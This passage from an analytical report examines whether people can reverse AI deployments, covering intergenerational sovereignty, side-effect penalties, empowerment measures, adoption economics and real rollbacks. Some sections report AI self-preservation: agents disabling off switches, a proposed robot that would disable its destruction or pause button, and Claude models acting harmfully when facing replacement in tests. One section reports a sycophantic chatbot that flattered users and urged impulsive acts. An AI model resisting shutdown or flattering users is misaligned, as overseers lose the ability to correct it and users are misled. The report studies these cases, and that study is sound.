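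The sinking of the Titanic shows how a failure at one level can spread to the level above. Chin and colleagues note that the ship could have stayed afloat with four of its watertight compartments flooded, but the iceberg opened five. Even then, with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers would probably have reached New York, though late and cold. Because there were too few lifeboats, more than half the people on board died. Whether a failure spreads depends largely on the backups available at the next level up.

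The loss of a skill need not spread. Few people today can light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but they can buy matches, which have made them better at lighting fires. Chin and colleagues use this example to argue that losing skills to AI is not always bad, provided that people gain new skills, their overall capacity grows, and they have access to the technology. Access is easy to secure for matches, which are cheap and easy to store, but much harder for a scan-reading system whose only supplier can triple the price.

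A health service uses its radiology department to get scans read well, and it wants scans read well to keep patients healthy. If it loses the department but can switch to a competing system or send scans to a neighbouring region, it has lost one means and kept both goals. One objection is that this makes control too easy to claim, because some higher goal nearly always survives. Chin and colleagues answer that any claim about control has to specify who is in control and at what level. The Titanic's survivors could still pursue their goal of reaching America, while the passengers who drowned could no longer pursue any goal. Likewise, a region could be in control of its health policy while some of its patients had lost control of everything that mattered to them.

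### What earlier generations could not undo

Once farming had spread and populations had grown, people could not return to hunting and gathering, because wild food would have fed only a fraction of them. No industrial country could give up electricity on terms its citizens would accept. Yet some of the generations that inherited these technologies governed themselves. They extended the vote, rewrote constitutions, and decided who should own the power stations and what fuel to burn in them. If control required the power to undo a change, none of them would have controlled farming or electricity. Many self-governing societies have lived well with a technology they could not reverse, and one such case is enough for the argument.

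The best-known statement of the underlying ideal comes from Thomas Jefferson, who wrote to James Madison in September 1789 that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living" and that the dead have no rights over it. He therefore proposed that every law, including the constitution, should lapse after 19 years unless a majority voted to renew it. He calculated that most of a generation would die in that time.

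Jefferson's plan would be the most thorough form of revisability, but it would not make changes reversible. If a law authorising a canal lapsed, the canal would still be there. His word "usufruct" also implies a limit that people often forget. Usufruct is a legal right to use property and enjoy what it produces without destroying it, so the living would owe something to whoever used the earth after them.

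Three papers in Intergenerational Justice Review's *Constitutions as Intergenerational Contracts* (2016) discuss what remains of Jefferson's ideal. The philosopher Iñigo González-Ricoy defines the sovereignty of future generations as their ability to live under rules they choose. He and Axel Gosseries, also a philosopher, edited *Institutions for Future Generations* (2016), which includes Gosseries's chapter "Generational Sovereignty." González-Ricoy borrows Gosseries's description of constitutions as a double-edged sword, meaning that they can protect later generations' rights while making their own rules hard for those generations to change.

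Sovereignty in this sense concerns rules, so a generation can have it and still inherit consequences it cannot reverse. It is still demanding because, as González-Ricoy points out, it depends on what people could do, whether or not they ever do it. A generation that liked all its inherited laws would still lack sovereignty if it could not change them.

Shai Agmon's paper shows that Jefferson's plan would not give everyone the consent it promised. People who came of age just after a vote would wait almost 19 years for their turn, and voters who rejected the laws would still have to obey them. Voting more often would shorten the wait, but Agmon thinks it would make the plan impractical. In the third paper, Michael Rose argues that no generation can fully determine its own circumstances. That would require a blank slate and everybody, past and future, being alive at the same time. Every generation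 inherits its political, economic and ecological conditions, and even its existence, from people it never chose. Rose concludes that stable democratic institutions do more for later generations than laws that expire.

If Rose is right, farming and electricity are ordinary examples of what every generation inherits, and self-governing people have always had to start from what they inherited. This is strong evidence against the claim that control always requires the power to undo changes, but weaker evidence that people can safely adopt AI in the same way. Many people who lived with farming and electricity had no say in how their countries were run, so the examples show that self-government is possible under these conditions, but not that it is likely.

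The older technologies also left economies and governments dependent on people, since ploughs and power stations could not draft laws or decide who received benefits. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, would end that dependence. Earlier generations could live with changes they could not undo because they kept their capacity to decide, which AI might weaken.

### Poor options, changed judgement and an unclear threshold

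A right to choose is worth little if people cannot realistically take any of the alternatives. Jefferson and Madison debated a version of this problem. Madison thought that a generation that could repeal a law but left it in place had tacitly accepted it. Jefferson disagreed, partly for practical reasons that Agmon summarises: people find it hard to assemble, many take no part in politics, and their representatives may have interests of their own. A law could therefore survive for decades after most people had stopped wanting it.

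Chin and colleagues describe an organisation that buys an AI system at great expense to pursue certain goals and later wants to pursue different ones. Nobody forbids the change, but replacing the system would cost so much that the organisation keeps its old goals. They count this as a way of losing control, because the organisation can no longer reset its goals. The example therefore shows that a Future-choice requirement is not enough if it guarantees only formal rights. Supporters of a stronger version can agree that people in this position have lost control.

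Chin and colleagues' definition ties control to reaching attainable goals, so people can stay in control by wanting less. For example, a region that could no longer judge its own scans might stop wanting to. Chin and colleagues partly address this by counting it as a loss of control when people give up at the first failure, or change their smaller goals in ways that defeat their larger ones. But if people lower their larger goals too, they could meet all four conditions and still have lost a great deal.

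A harder objection is that people who have used a technology for years may judge it with habits and preferences that it has given them. Chin and colleagues discuss AI recommendations that slowly change what people want, while those people experience the new wishes as their own. Thompson's standard excludes impulsive and uninformed judgements, but a settled, well-informed judgement can still be a product of the technology it is supposed to assess.

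Such influences cannot all count against people's competence, or nobody would be competent to judge electricity, which every voter grew up with. A more reasonable test is whether people can still examine what influenced them and reject it. For the health service, that might depend on whether anyone can still read scans well enough to tell the board when the software is wrong.

González-Ricoy gives the example of a man who, before an evening of drinking, hands his phone to a friend and asks the friend not to let him call his ex-wife. When the friend later refuses to return the phone, the man has not lost his sovereignty, because he made the decision while sober. A generation that could still judge AI independently might protect some of that ability in a similar way, for instance by requiring hospitals to keep doctors who read scans unaided. Any such protection would have to be narrow, however,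 because drunkenness is usually obvious, whereas people who think their successors' judgement is impaired may only disagree with them.

It is also unclear how much choice is enough. Thompson offers two standards and does not choose between them. The less demanding one adapts John Locke's rule that people may take land if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Each generation would have to leave its successors at least as much capacity for collective decisions as it has. The more demanding one would require each generation to increase its successors' control as far as it can without reducing its own.

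Like the Undo requirement, the less demanding standard uses a baseline, and that baseline can fall over time. If one generation leaves its successors less capacity than it had, they owe the next generation only the reduced amount. Control could gradually disappear over a century even if each generation fell only slightly short. The more demanding standard is less vulnerable to this problem, but Thompson admits that it may require too much of earlier generations.

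Chin and colleagues do not set a threshold either. They leave it to people in each situation to decide which goals are plausible and how reliably they must be able to achieve them. An engineer can require a machine to work 95% of the time, but there is no comparable figure for a democracy. Some cases are still clear, since a society whose votes change nothing has lost control by any standard. The vagueness matters most when change is slow, because people may pass the threshold without any one step seeming decisive.

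### The reversals that future choice requires

Supporters of the Future-choice requirement can answer these objections only by insisting that people's choices be competent and effective. Once they do, their own view commits them to some reversals:

1. People control AI only if they can still make competent and effective choices about what happens next.
2. Competent choice takes informed judgement and working institutions, and effective choice takes the means to carry a decision out.
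3. A deployment can destroy some of these abilities.
4. Sometimes people can recover a lost ability only by reversing part of what the deployment changed.
5. In those cases, people are in control only if they can carry out that reversal.

Chin and colleagues' practical advice fits this conclusion, although their definition of control does not mention undoing. They recommend that organisations introduce AI in small, reversible steps. They draw on the Peter Principle, which says that employees are promoted until they reach a job they cannot do. They suggest giving an AI system more responsibility until it does worse than the people or tools it replaced, and then going back one step. They also recommend a fallback plan for keeping essential capacities if the organisation ever withdraws the AI entirely.

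Thompson proposes something similar for democracy. An independent body of trustees could require a government that had damaged later citizens' political interests to pay into a fund. The money would go towards repairing the democratic process, for example by correcting faults in voting systems, and not to individuals. Thompson presents the idea as speculative and expects the fund to be too small for major damage. Still, it shows that his theory calls for restoring later citizens' ability to decide, whether or not they recover anything else.

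The fourth step of the derivation limits how much people have to reverse. If a substitute restores the lost ability, they do not need to return to the earlier arrangement. The health service needs somebody who can tell how well the software works in order to choose competently, and another way to get its scans read in order to choose effectively. A small team of radiologists and a standing agreement with a neighbouring region might provide both, without the old department. Somebody who defines reversibility by function, as Verbruggen does, might call this a reversal.

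The requirement also applies before anything has gone wrong. A region that loses all its radiologists has nobody left to train new ones, so it has to protect its ability to train them while it still has some. If, as Thompson argues, present citizens cannot know what later ones will want, they also cannot know which abilities later ones will need to get it. They therefore have reason to keep more ways back open than any particular danger would justify. This brings the Future-choice requirement close to Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, and raises the same question of how much to spend on keeping options open.

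Supporters of the two requirements still disagree about losses that leave later choices intact, such as the deaths from missed tumours. Both sides can call those deaths a grave wrong. But before the purchase, only supporters of the Undo requirement could have objected to the risk of such deaths as a loss of control. Supporters of the Future-choice requirement would have had to object on grounds of safety or justice.

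The two sides would also spend money differently afterwards. Supporters of the Undo requirement have a reason to rebuild the radiology department because the deployment destroyed it. Supporters of the Future-choice requirement would rebuild it only if the region could not judge or replace the software without the department. Otherwise, they might spend the money on screening more people for cancer.

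## Measuring ways back and remaining options

If a region cannot rebuild its radiology department, how much control it has lost depends partly on what else it can still do. A small model can separate losing the way back from losing other options, and show when one happens without the other. Computer scientists have built more complex versions to stop AI agents from doing needless damage, and economists have used related models to study how fast people should adopt a technology they may be unable to abandon.

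### A map of states and costs

The model represents the world as a set of states, each a complete condition that things could be in. Actions lead from one state to another at some cost. The lowest cost of getting from state *x* to state *y* is *c*(*x*, *y*), which is infinite if no sequence of actions leads from *x* to *y*.

Reversibility concerns a single destination, the baseline *b*. A change that leads to the present state *s* is strictly irreversible when the cost of returning, *c*(*s*, *b*), is infinite, and practically irreversible when that cost is finite but higher than people will accept. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) similarly calls a decision irreversible if the expected cost of reversing it is large, whether that cost is physical, legal, financial or political. Future choice concerns the whole option set, which contains every state that people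 can reach from *s* within their budget.

Suppose the regional health service can spend 10 million euros on changing how it reads scans. Before it bought the AI system, it had four options. It could keep its own radiologists at no extra cost, buy supplier A's system for 4 million, buy a rival system for 4 million, or pay 5 million to send its scans to the neighbouring region.

The service chose supplier A. Five years later, it can keep that system, switch to the rival for 3 million, use the neighbouring region for 5 million, or spend 8 million building on the system to screen the whole population for cancer. It could not afford the screening before, because it would have had to buy the system first, for a total of 12 million. The service still has four options, as it did before, but it cannot go back to its old radiology department, because rebuilding it would cost 40 million.

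By contrast, the village that can only open or close its sluice gate can fully reverse its decision but never has more than two options.

Either capacity can therefore exist without the other, but the relationship between them is not symmetrical. If the service could return to its old state at a cost of *k*, then anything it could once have reached for *c* would now cost at most *k* + *c*, because it could go back and start from there. A low-cost way back preserves nearly all of the old options, though these may be few, as in the village, which never had more. Having many options does not guarantee a way back, so Collingridge's equivalence between correcting decisions and keeping options open holds in only one direction.

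This guarantee holds only if the return is complete. If the service rehired its radiologists but the neighbouring region had meanwhile stopped accepting outside scans, the service would not be back in its old state, and it would have lost one of its old options.

### Penalties for closing off options

Computer scientists began measuring lost options because AI agents do damage that nobody thought to forbid. An agent told to cross a room quickly will break a vase in its path if its instructions don't mention vases. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) reduced an agent's reward when it moved the world away from a baseline. They chose this penalty over a ban because some tasks need irreversible steps, such as breaking eggs for an omelette.

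They defined the reachability of state *y* from state *x*, written *R*(*x*, *y*), as the highest expected value of *γ* to the power *N*, where *N* is the number of steps the agent needs to get from *x* to *y* and *γ* is a number no greater than 1 that makes distant states count for less. If *γ* is 1, reachability is the agent's best chance of ever reaching *y*.

The simplest penalty is 1 − *R*(*s*, *b*), which measures how hard it is to return to the baseline. Its weakness is that the agent incurs the full penalty as soon as it does anything irreversible. If it breaks one of a hundred vases, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid breaking the rest. An all-or-nothing version of the Undo requirement has the same weakness, because it gives no reason to limit further losses once a service has no way back.

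Relative reachability avoids this by looking at every state, not only the baseline:

*d*(*s*, *b*) = (1/|*X*|) × Σ max(*R*(*b*, *x*) − *R*(*s*, *x*), 0)

Here *X* is the set of all states, |*X*| is the number of states, and the sum runs over each state *x* in *X*. The formula averages how much harder each state has become to reach than it was from the baseline. States that have become easier to reach count as zero.

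The health service's map has five states. If a state scores 1 when the service can afford to reach it and 0 when it can't, the service has lost one state out of five, so its relative reachability penalty is 0.2. The simpler penalty would be 1, the maximum. The original measure doesn't use a budget. It accounts for the time needed to reach a state but not for other costs, which Krakovna and colleagues listed as something to add.

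*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses goals instead of states. It considers designers who give an agent the wrong goal, notice the mistake and correct it. The correction comes too late if the agent has already done irreversible damage, such as a factory robot breaking an expensive machine that the corrected goal requires.

Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

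penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing)|

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could still earn on extra goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*. The formula compares this with the most it could earn after doing nothing. The agent's reward is its ordinary reward minus *λ* times the scaled penalty, where *λ* sets how cautious the agent should be.

The extra goals do not need to include the correct one. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and in their tests on small grids as few as five were enough to prevent the damage. They attribute this to overlap between goals, since a broken machine makes many different products harder to produce. Thompson similarly argues that later citizens' capacity to decide is worth protecting because nobody knows what they will want. Goals probably overlap less in a society than on a small grid, where one blocked corridor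 affects nearly everything. Losing a region's radiologists, for example, would hardly affect most goals picked at random.

Their penalty also counts gains, which matters when an agent can disable its off switch. Being switched off would end the agent's ability to pursue any goal, so disabling the switch gives it more ability than doing nothing would, and a penalty on losses alone would ignore that gain. In one comparison by Krakovna and colleagues, agents with several loss-only penalties disabled the switch, while agents with penalties on all change left it alone. But penalties on all change also discourage improvements. For the health service, the new screening programme would count against the system as much as the lost department, giving a penalty of 0.4.

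Later work has made the degree of caution easier to set. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts *λ* while the agent runs, with a statistical guarantee on how often bad outcomes occur in the long run.

### Choosing the baseline

All these penalties need a baseline, and a poor choice can make an agent misbehave. The obvious baseline, the state of the world when the agent started, makes the penalty count every irreversible change as damage, even changes the agent didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so agents using this baseline with the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty took the sushi off the belt.

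Another baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. In a second test, a vase is about to fall off the end of the belt, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. Under several penalties, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because it was broken in the baseline world.

The third baseline, which both research groups favour, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalised only once for each change and has no incentive to undo a good result. Because some damage appears later, the comparison has to include the predicted later effects of both acting and doing nothing. Combined with relative reachability or attainable utility, this baseline avoided the bad behaviour in the sushi and vase tests. It still fails when doing nothing would be disastrous. A self-driving car that did nothing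 on a winding road would crash and spill the passenger's coffee anyway, so this baseline would never penalise the car for spilling it.

Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline assumes something about what makes the world suit people's goals. The source of that fit might be the initial arrangement of things, the processes already under way at the start, or processes that keep responding to the agent's actions, including other people's reactions.

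The baseline could be the health service as it was before it bought the system, or as it would be today if it had never bought it. Comparing each year's decision with doing nothing that year would be easier, but small losses could then add up unnoticed, as they could under Thompson's less demanding standard. A department that loses a tenth of its staff every year has lost about 41% after five years. An agent that is penalized at every step accumulates the full penalty, but a hospital board that only asks whether this year's loss is acceptable may never calculate the total loss.

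### Counting what people can still do

Empowerment measures present influence and needs no baseline. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, developed it for organisms and robots, having introduced the idea a few years earlier. They observed that sugar for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person all increase the number of things each can do. The formula is

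*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*′)

*A* is the sequence of actions over the next few steps, and *S*′ is what the agent's sensors register afterwards. *I* is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one gives about the other. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. As *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains, when each sequence of actions has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can detect.

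Only outcomes the agent can perceive count toward empowerment, so Klyubin and colleagues describe it as the options that are both available and visible to the agent. If the health service could not tell a good scan-reading system from a bad one, the choice between them would add nothing to its empowerment, even if it had the legal right to switch.

If the service can tell its four options apart, its empowerment is 2 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 4) both before and after the purchase. Krakovna and colleagues noted that a measure based on the number of options misses this kind of exchange. An agent could destroy one thing, make something else possible, and leave empowerment unchanged.

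| Measure | What it measures | Result for the health service |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | How hard it is to return to the baseline | 1, a complete loss |
| Relative reachability | Average loss of access to all states | 0.2 |
| Attainable utility, with one goal per state | Average change in access, up or down | 0.4 |
| Empowerment | Number of distinguishable outcomes | 2 bits before and after |

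The same purchase therefore counts as a total loss under one measure and no loss under another. Unreachability is closest to the Undo requirement, and empowerment is closest to the Future-choice requirement. Relative reachability falls between them because it counts the loss of the old department, but only as one lost option among others.

An option count can also be high when the options are worthless. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and a robot that can set up the surroundings in either of two ways. In the first, the person can flip any of seven switches unrelated to the goals. With eight choices at each of three steps (one switch or none), this makes 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits. In the second, the switches do nothing,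 but the person can reach any of the four goals. This makes only 13 distinguishable histories, or about 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would therefore choose the first setup.

They also describe an interface that responds reliably but always wrongly, so that each request produces what a different request should have produced. An observer could work out from the result what the person wanted, but the person would never get it. Clear and varied responses to people's choices are therefore weak evidence that people are in control.

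### Measuring human power

Reachability and attainable utility are also limited because they measure what the AI agent can do, not what people can do, as Heitzig and Potham (2026) point out in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. For example, a factory robot could keep every room open to itself while locking the workers out.

In an earlier version of their work, Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a measure based on the goals people could attain. A person's power is

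*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)²

where *V*(*g*) is the probability that the person would attain goal *g* if they tried. The estimate allows for human mistakes and for what other people are likely to do. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, while someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, has 0 bits. By this measure, a rival scan-reading system that the service had only an even chance of getting to work would count as a quarter of an option.

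Heitzig and Potham then combine individual scores so that great power for a few cannot make up for others' loss of power. In their preferred version, if a person loses their last choice between two goals, no increase in power for someone who already had at least that much can offset the loss. An AI system would act to raise this combined score over time, without being told what anyone wants or trying to guess it.

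In all five training runs of a small simulation, a robot trained this way learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside so that a person could go through. This task is much simpler than running a health service, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach.

In their analysis of irreversible actions, the robot would sometimes ask for confirmation before acting, because acting ends the person's chance to change their mind. It would eventually obey, since a person whose orders are never carried out has no power either. In one example in the 2026 version, where the person gives a mistaken answer 10% of the time, the robot acts after an order and one confirmation.

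The robot would usually also let people pause it, but it would disable a button that destroyed it, because destroying it would permanently remove its help and reduce what people could achieve. If it judged itself helpful enough, it might even disable the pause button.

So an AI system designed to keep people's options open could prevent them from reversing its deployment. It would be acting on a Future-choice standard but violating the Undo requirement. A supporter of the Future-choice requirement could object that the ability to get rid of the system is an important option. That seems right, but the score includes that option, and the help the robot provides can still outweigh it. To partly remedy dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume a small chance that it will later start acting randomly or against people's interests. This would give it a reason to leave people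 able to manage without it.

*From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) uses "reversible" for something less demanding than a return to the past. It counts a group of AI agents as reversible as long as some authorised intervention can make a specified harmful effect rare without giving up required service. What the agents have learned and the physical consequences of what they did may remain. Despite its name, this standard is much closer to the Future-choice requirement.

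### The price of a way back

None of these measures shows how much a way back is worth. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, approached that question by studying irreversible decisions with uncertain results, such as building on a wild area. Someone who builds now cannot use what they learn later. Waiting therefore has an additional value, known as quasi-option value, which a calculation based on average outcomes leaves out.

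Suppose the health service is choosing for two periods. In each period, a good AI system is worth 10, a bad one −12, and keeping the radiologists 0. The system has a 0.6 probability of being good, and the service learns whether it is good after the first period.

On average, using the system for one period is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2, so adopting it permanently is worth 2.4. If the service waits, it gains nothing in the first period. But if it learns the system's quality while waiting, for instance because other regions publish their results, it then adopts only a good system, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. A planner who ignored the chance to learn would value waiting at only 1.2, the average gain from one period of use, and would adopt at once. The quasi-option value is the difference between these two values of waiting, 6 − 1.2 = 4.8.

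Now suppose the service can adopt the system and abandon it after the first period at a cost of *k*. It would abandon a bad system for any *k* up to 12. Adoption is then worth 1.2 in the first period and 6 − 0.4*k* in the second, or 7.2 − 0.4*k* in total. This is better than waiting if *k* is below 3.

| Choice | Value |
|---|---|
| Adopt permanently | 2.4 |
| Wait, if waiting reveals quality | 6 |
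| Wait, if only use reveals quality | 1.2 |
| Adopt, with a way back costing *k* | 7.2 − 0.4*k* |
| Adopt with no way back, but with a new alternative worth 1 if the system is bad | 7.6 |

The case for waiting depends on learning something in the meantime. If a service can find out whether the system is good only by using it, the service learns nothing by waiting, and waiting is worth 1.2. Adopting at once is then better, even if adoption is permanent.

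In the last row, the service can never go back, but if the system proves bad, a new alternative worth 1 appears, such as a better system from another supplier. Adoption is then worth 1.2 + 6 + 0.4 = 7.6. This service is therefore better off than one that can undo its decision at no cost, which gets 7.2. In this calculation, a return that costs *k* is worth the same as a new alternative worth −*k*. This supports the Future-choice requirement, at least for people who care only about the total.

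However, "undoing" here means only stopping. In the bad case, the service has already lost 12 in the first period, which even a free way back doesn't recover. If the service could also repair that damage completely and at no cost, adoption would be worth 0.6 × 20 = 12. The gap between 12 and 7.2 is the expected harm that remains after withdrawal, which the Undo requirement covers and the Future-choice requirement does not. Some of that harm would be patients' deaths, so the service could never fully close the gap.

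The example also partly answers Croy's question about how much to spend on flexibility. If the only alternative is permanent adoption, the service should pay up to 4.8 in advance for a free way back. If it can learn by waiting, it should pay no more than 1.2, because waiting is already worth 6. Both figures depend on the probabilities and losses, which Collingridge thought nobody would know early enough.

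### How fast to adopt AI

Two recent economic models address how quickly a whole society should adopt AI when it may be harmful and hard to abandon. Their conclusions differ, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about how people learn of the harm.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and sectors that have adopted it may then be unable to switch back. They suggest that schools might be unable to give up language models even after learning that the models harmed students.

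While no disaster happens, people gradually become more confident that none will. A sector should adopt the new technology once

gain now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *L*

Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster will ever come, and *λ* is how quickly it would arrive if one were coming. *η* is the chance that the sector would be stuck with the technology, and *L* is the total loss from being stuck. Irreversibility is the only reason to delay in this model, so if sectors can always switch back (*η* = 0), each should adopt as soon as the new technology produces more than the old one.

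In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best course is usually to adopt a new technology slowly at first and faster later, starting with the sectors where it could do least harm. After a certain time, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. This is partly because they assume that the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. Rapid growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses little of the total. Private firms adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. Taxes tailored to each sector could correct this. If those are impractical, governments could improve matters by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low.

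In this model, people learn at the same rate however much they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that only use reveals harm, and that wider use reveals it sooner. According to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, he assumes this because misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers are all hard to assess outside the real world.

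Gans finds that if adoption is reversible, society should adopt AI fully and at once unless it is very pessimistic. The health service's figures are consistent with this. If the service could never learn more about the system, it should refuse it when the chance that the system is bad is above about 45%. If the service can learn by using the system and withdraw for free, it should try it even when that chance is as high as 62.5%.

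If adoption is irreversible, people still learn from using AI, but they must keep whatever they have adopted. It may then be best to adopt it only partially at first. In Gans's model, the chance of detecting a harmful technology equals the share of adoption. If the service adopts the system irreversibly in a share *x* of its hospitals, and extends it to the rest unless harm appears, the value is 1.2 + 6*x* − 4.8*x*², which is highest when *x* is 0.625. With a dozen hospitals, the service should start with seven or eight, which is worth about 3.07, compared with 2.4 for adopting everywhere at once.

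Under the same rule, a trial in two hospitals would be worth about 2.07, less than permanent adoption everywhere, because it would have only a one-in-six chance of revealing a bad system. That seems too pessimistic, since two hospitals could learn a great deal by reading thousands of scans and checking them against later diagnoses.

Which model fits better depends on the harm. A hospital can test software on old scans with known outcomes before adopting it, so waiting can reveal some of the tumours the software would miss. These tests cannot show how much skill the hospital's radiologists would lose over five years of relying on the software. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but their example of harm to students seems to fit Gans's assumption better.

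In each of the models, an easy way to reverse AI adoption is a reason to adopt sooner. Reversibility may be what makes early adoption reasonable for a cautious society, even though it can seem to slow new technology.

### Which options, whose options, and compared with what

Every calculation so far depends on somebody's list of what counts. Relative reachability gives each state the same weight, so a state that differs only in the colour of the hospital's waiting room counts as much as one with a working cancer service. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning better weights from human feedback. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a mathematical "sensor" to select which parts of the future matter to an agent, but somebody still has to design the sensor. Heitzig and Potham need a list of possible human goals, and they warn in their later paper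 that training could produce a "convenient" but inaccurate one. These measures make the count precise, but people still have to decide what is worth counting, so Croy's objection to counting options applies to them too.

It also matters whose options are counted. The service's four options belong to its board. A radiologist who has lost a career and a patient who would prefer a human reader have fewer options than before, but the figure of 2 bits leaves out their losses. In the two-period example, much of the gain of 10 might be savings for the service, while patients bear most of the loss of 12. Adding the gain and loss assumes that a benefit to one group can make up for harm to another. Heitzig and Potham's formula rules out some trades of this kind, but how strongly it protects the least powerful depends on a number its designers choose.

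The same is true of the baseline, which the parties have reasons to dispute. A radiologists' union would probably compare the department's current size with its size before the purchase. The supplier might prefer to compare it with the size it would have been without the purchase, given a national shortage of doctors. If a contract set the baseline at its latest renewal, the supplier would owe the service nothing for the radiologists who had left before that date.

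## Physical reversal: withdrawing systems, copies and actions

The regional health service could take the scan-reading software off its machines within a month. Its board would need only access to the machines, and would not have to settle on a baseline first. Physical reversal is usually the easiest part of undoing an AI deployment when one organisation runs the system and holds every copy. It becomes much harder once other people have copies or the system has acted on the world.

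### Putting an earlier version back

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers and users reach it over the internet, so the developer can replace it for everyone at once. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced an updated version of GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

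The company began the update on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday its staff could see something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they started putting the previous version back, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. The episode lasted about five days.

The sycophantic update could have stayed in use much longer. Some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and the users who tried the update liked it. The rollback was quick because OpenAI still had the old version and noticed the fault within days. It changed the answers users got afterward, but didn't undo anything they had already done on the model's advice.

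A company can also reverse a withdrawal. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many paying users objected, and Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company changed course within 24 hours. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reports that chief executive Sam Altman announced the model's wider return on 12 August. He promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

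That notice turned out to be 15 days. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and added that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Companies that had built the model into their own software kept access longer. In October 2026 OpenAI gave them three months' notice that their access would end on 14 January 2027, and that any versions they had adapted by further training would stop working then too. In all these episodes, users who wanted a decision reversed had to ask the company to do it.

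A retired model can come back only if somebody keeps its weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of future models it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. It did this partly for safety. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had taken harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, and Anthropic hopes that making retirement less final will make this less likely.

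Preserving a model is cheap, but offering it to the public costs more. Anthropic says this cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models it offers, so most retired models will stay in storage. Claude Opus 3 is an exception. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, without promising the same for other models. Anthropic can therefore reverse a retirement, but customers who depend on a stored model still have to find a replacement.

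### Taking robotaxis off the freeway

Sometimes no good earlier version exists, and the developer can only stop using the system for the task it does badly. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, began offering public freeway rides on 12 November 2025, according to CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways in San Francisco Bay Area*. It has since taken its cars off freeways across its network twice.

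The first withdrawal came on 19 May 2026, when Waymo took its cars off freeways the day after seven of them drove into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, covers all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. It lists the defect in 100% of them, so there was apparently no sound freeway version to restore. Waymo installed new software between 16 and 29 June. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, after 37 days, and public rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

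Despite the repair, three cars entered another construction zone on 5 November, and the next day a car tried to get past police vehicles holding back traffic. On 11 November, 105 days after public rides resumed, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the ban will last until the company shows that it has corrected the faults.

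The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. One followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had already finished the software update for it on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still developing a fix. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* counts eleven incidents involving closed freeway lanes since the start of October, three of them on 9 November. According to Waymo, none caused a collision or an injury.

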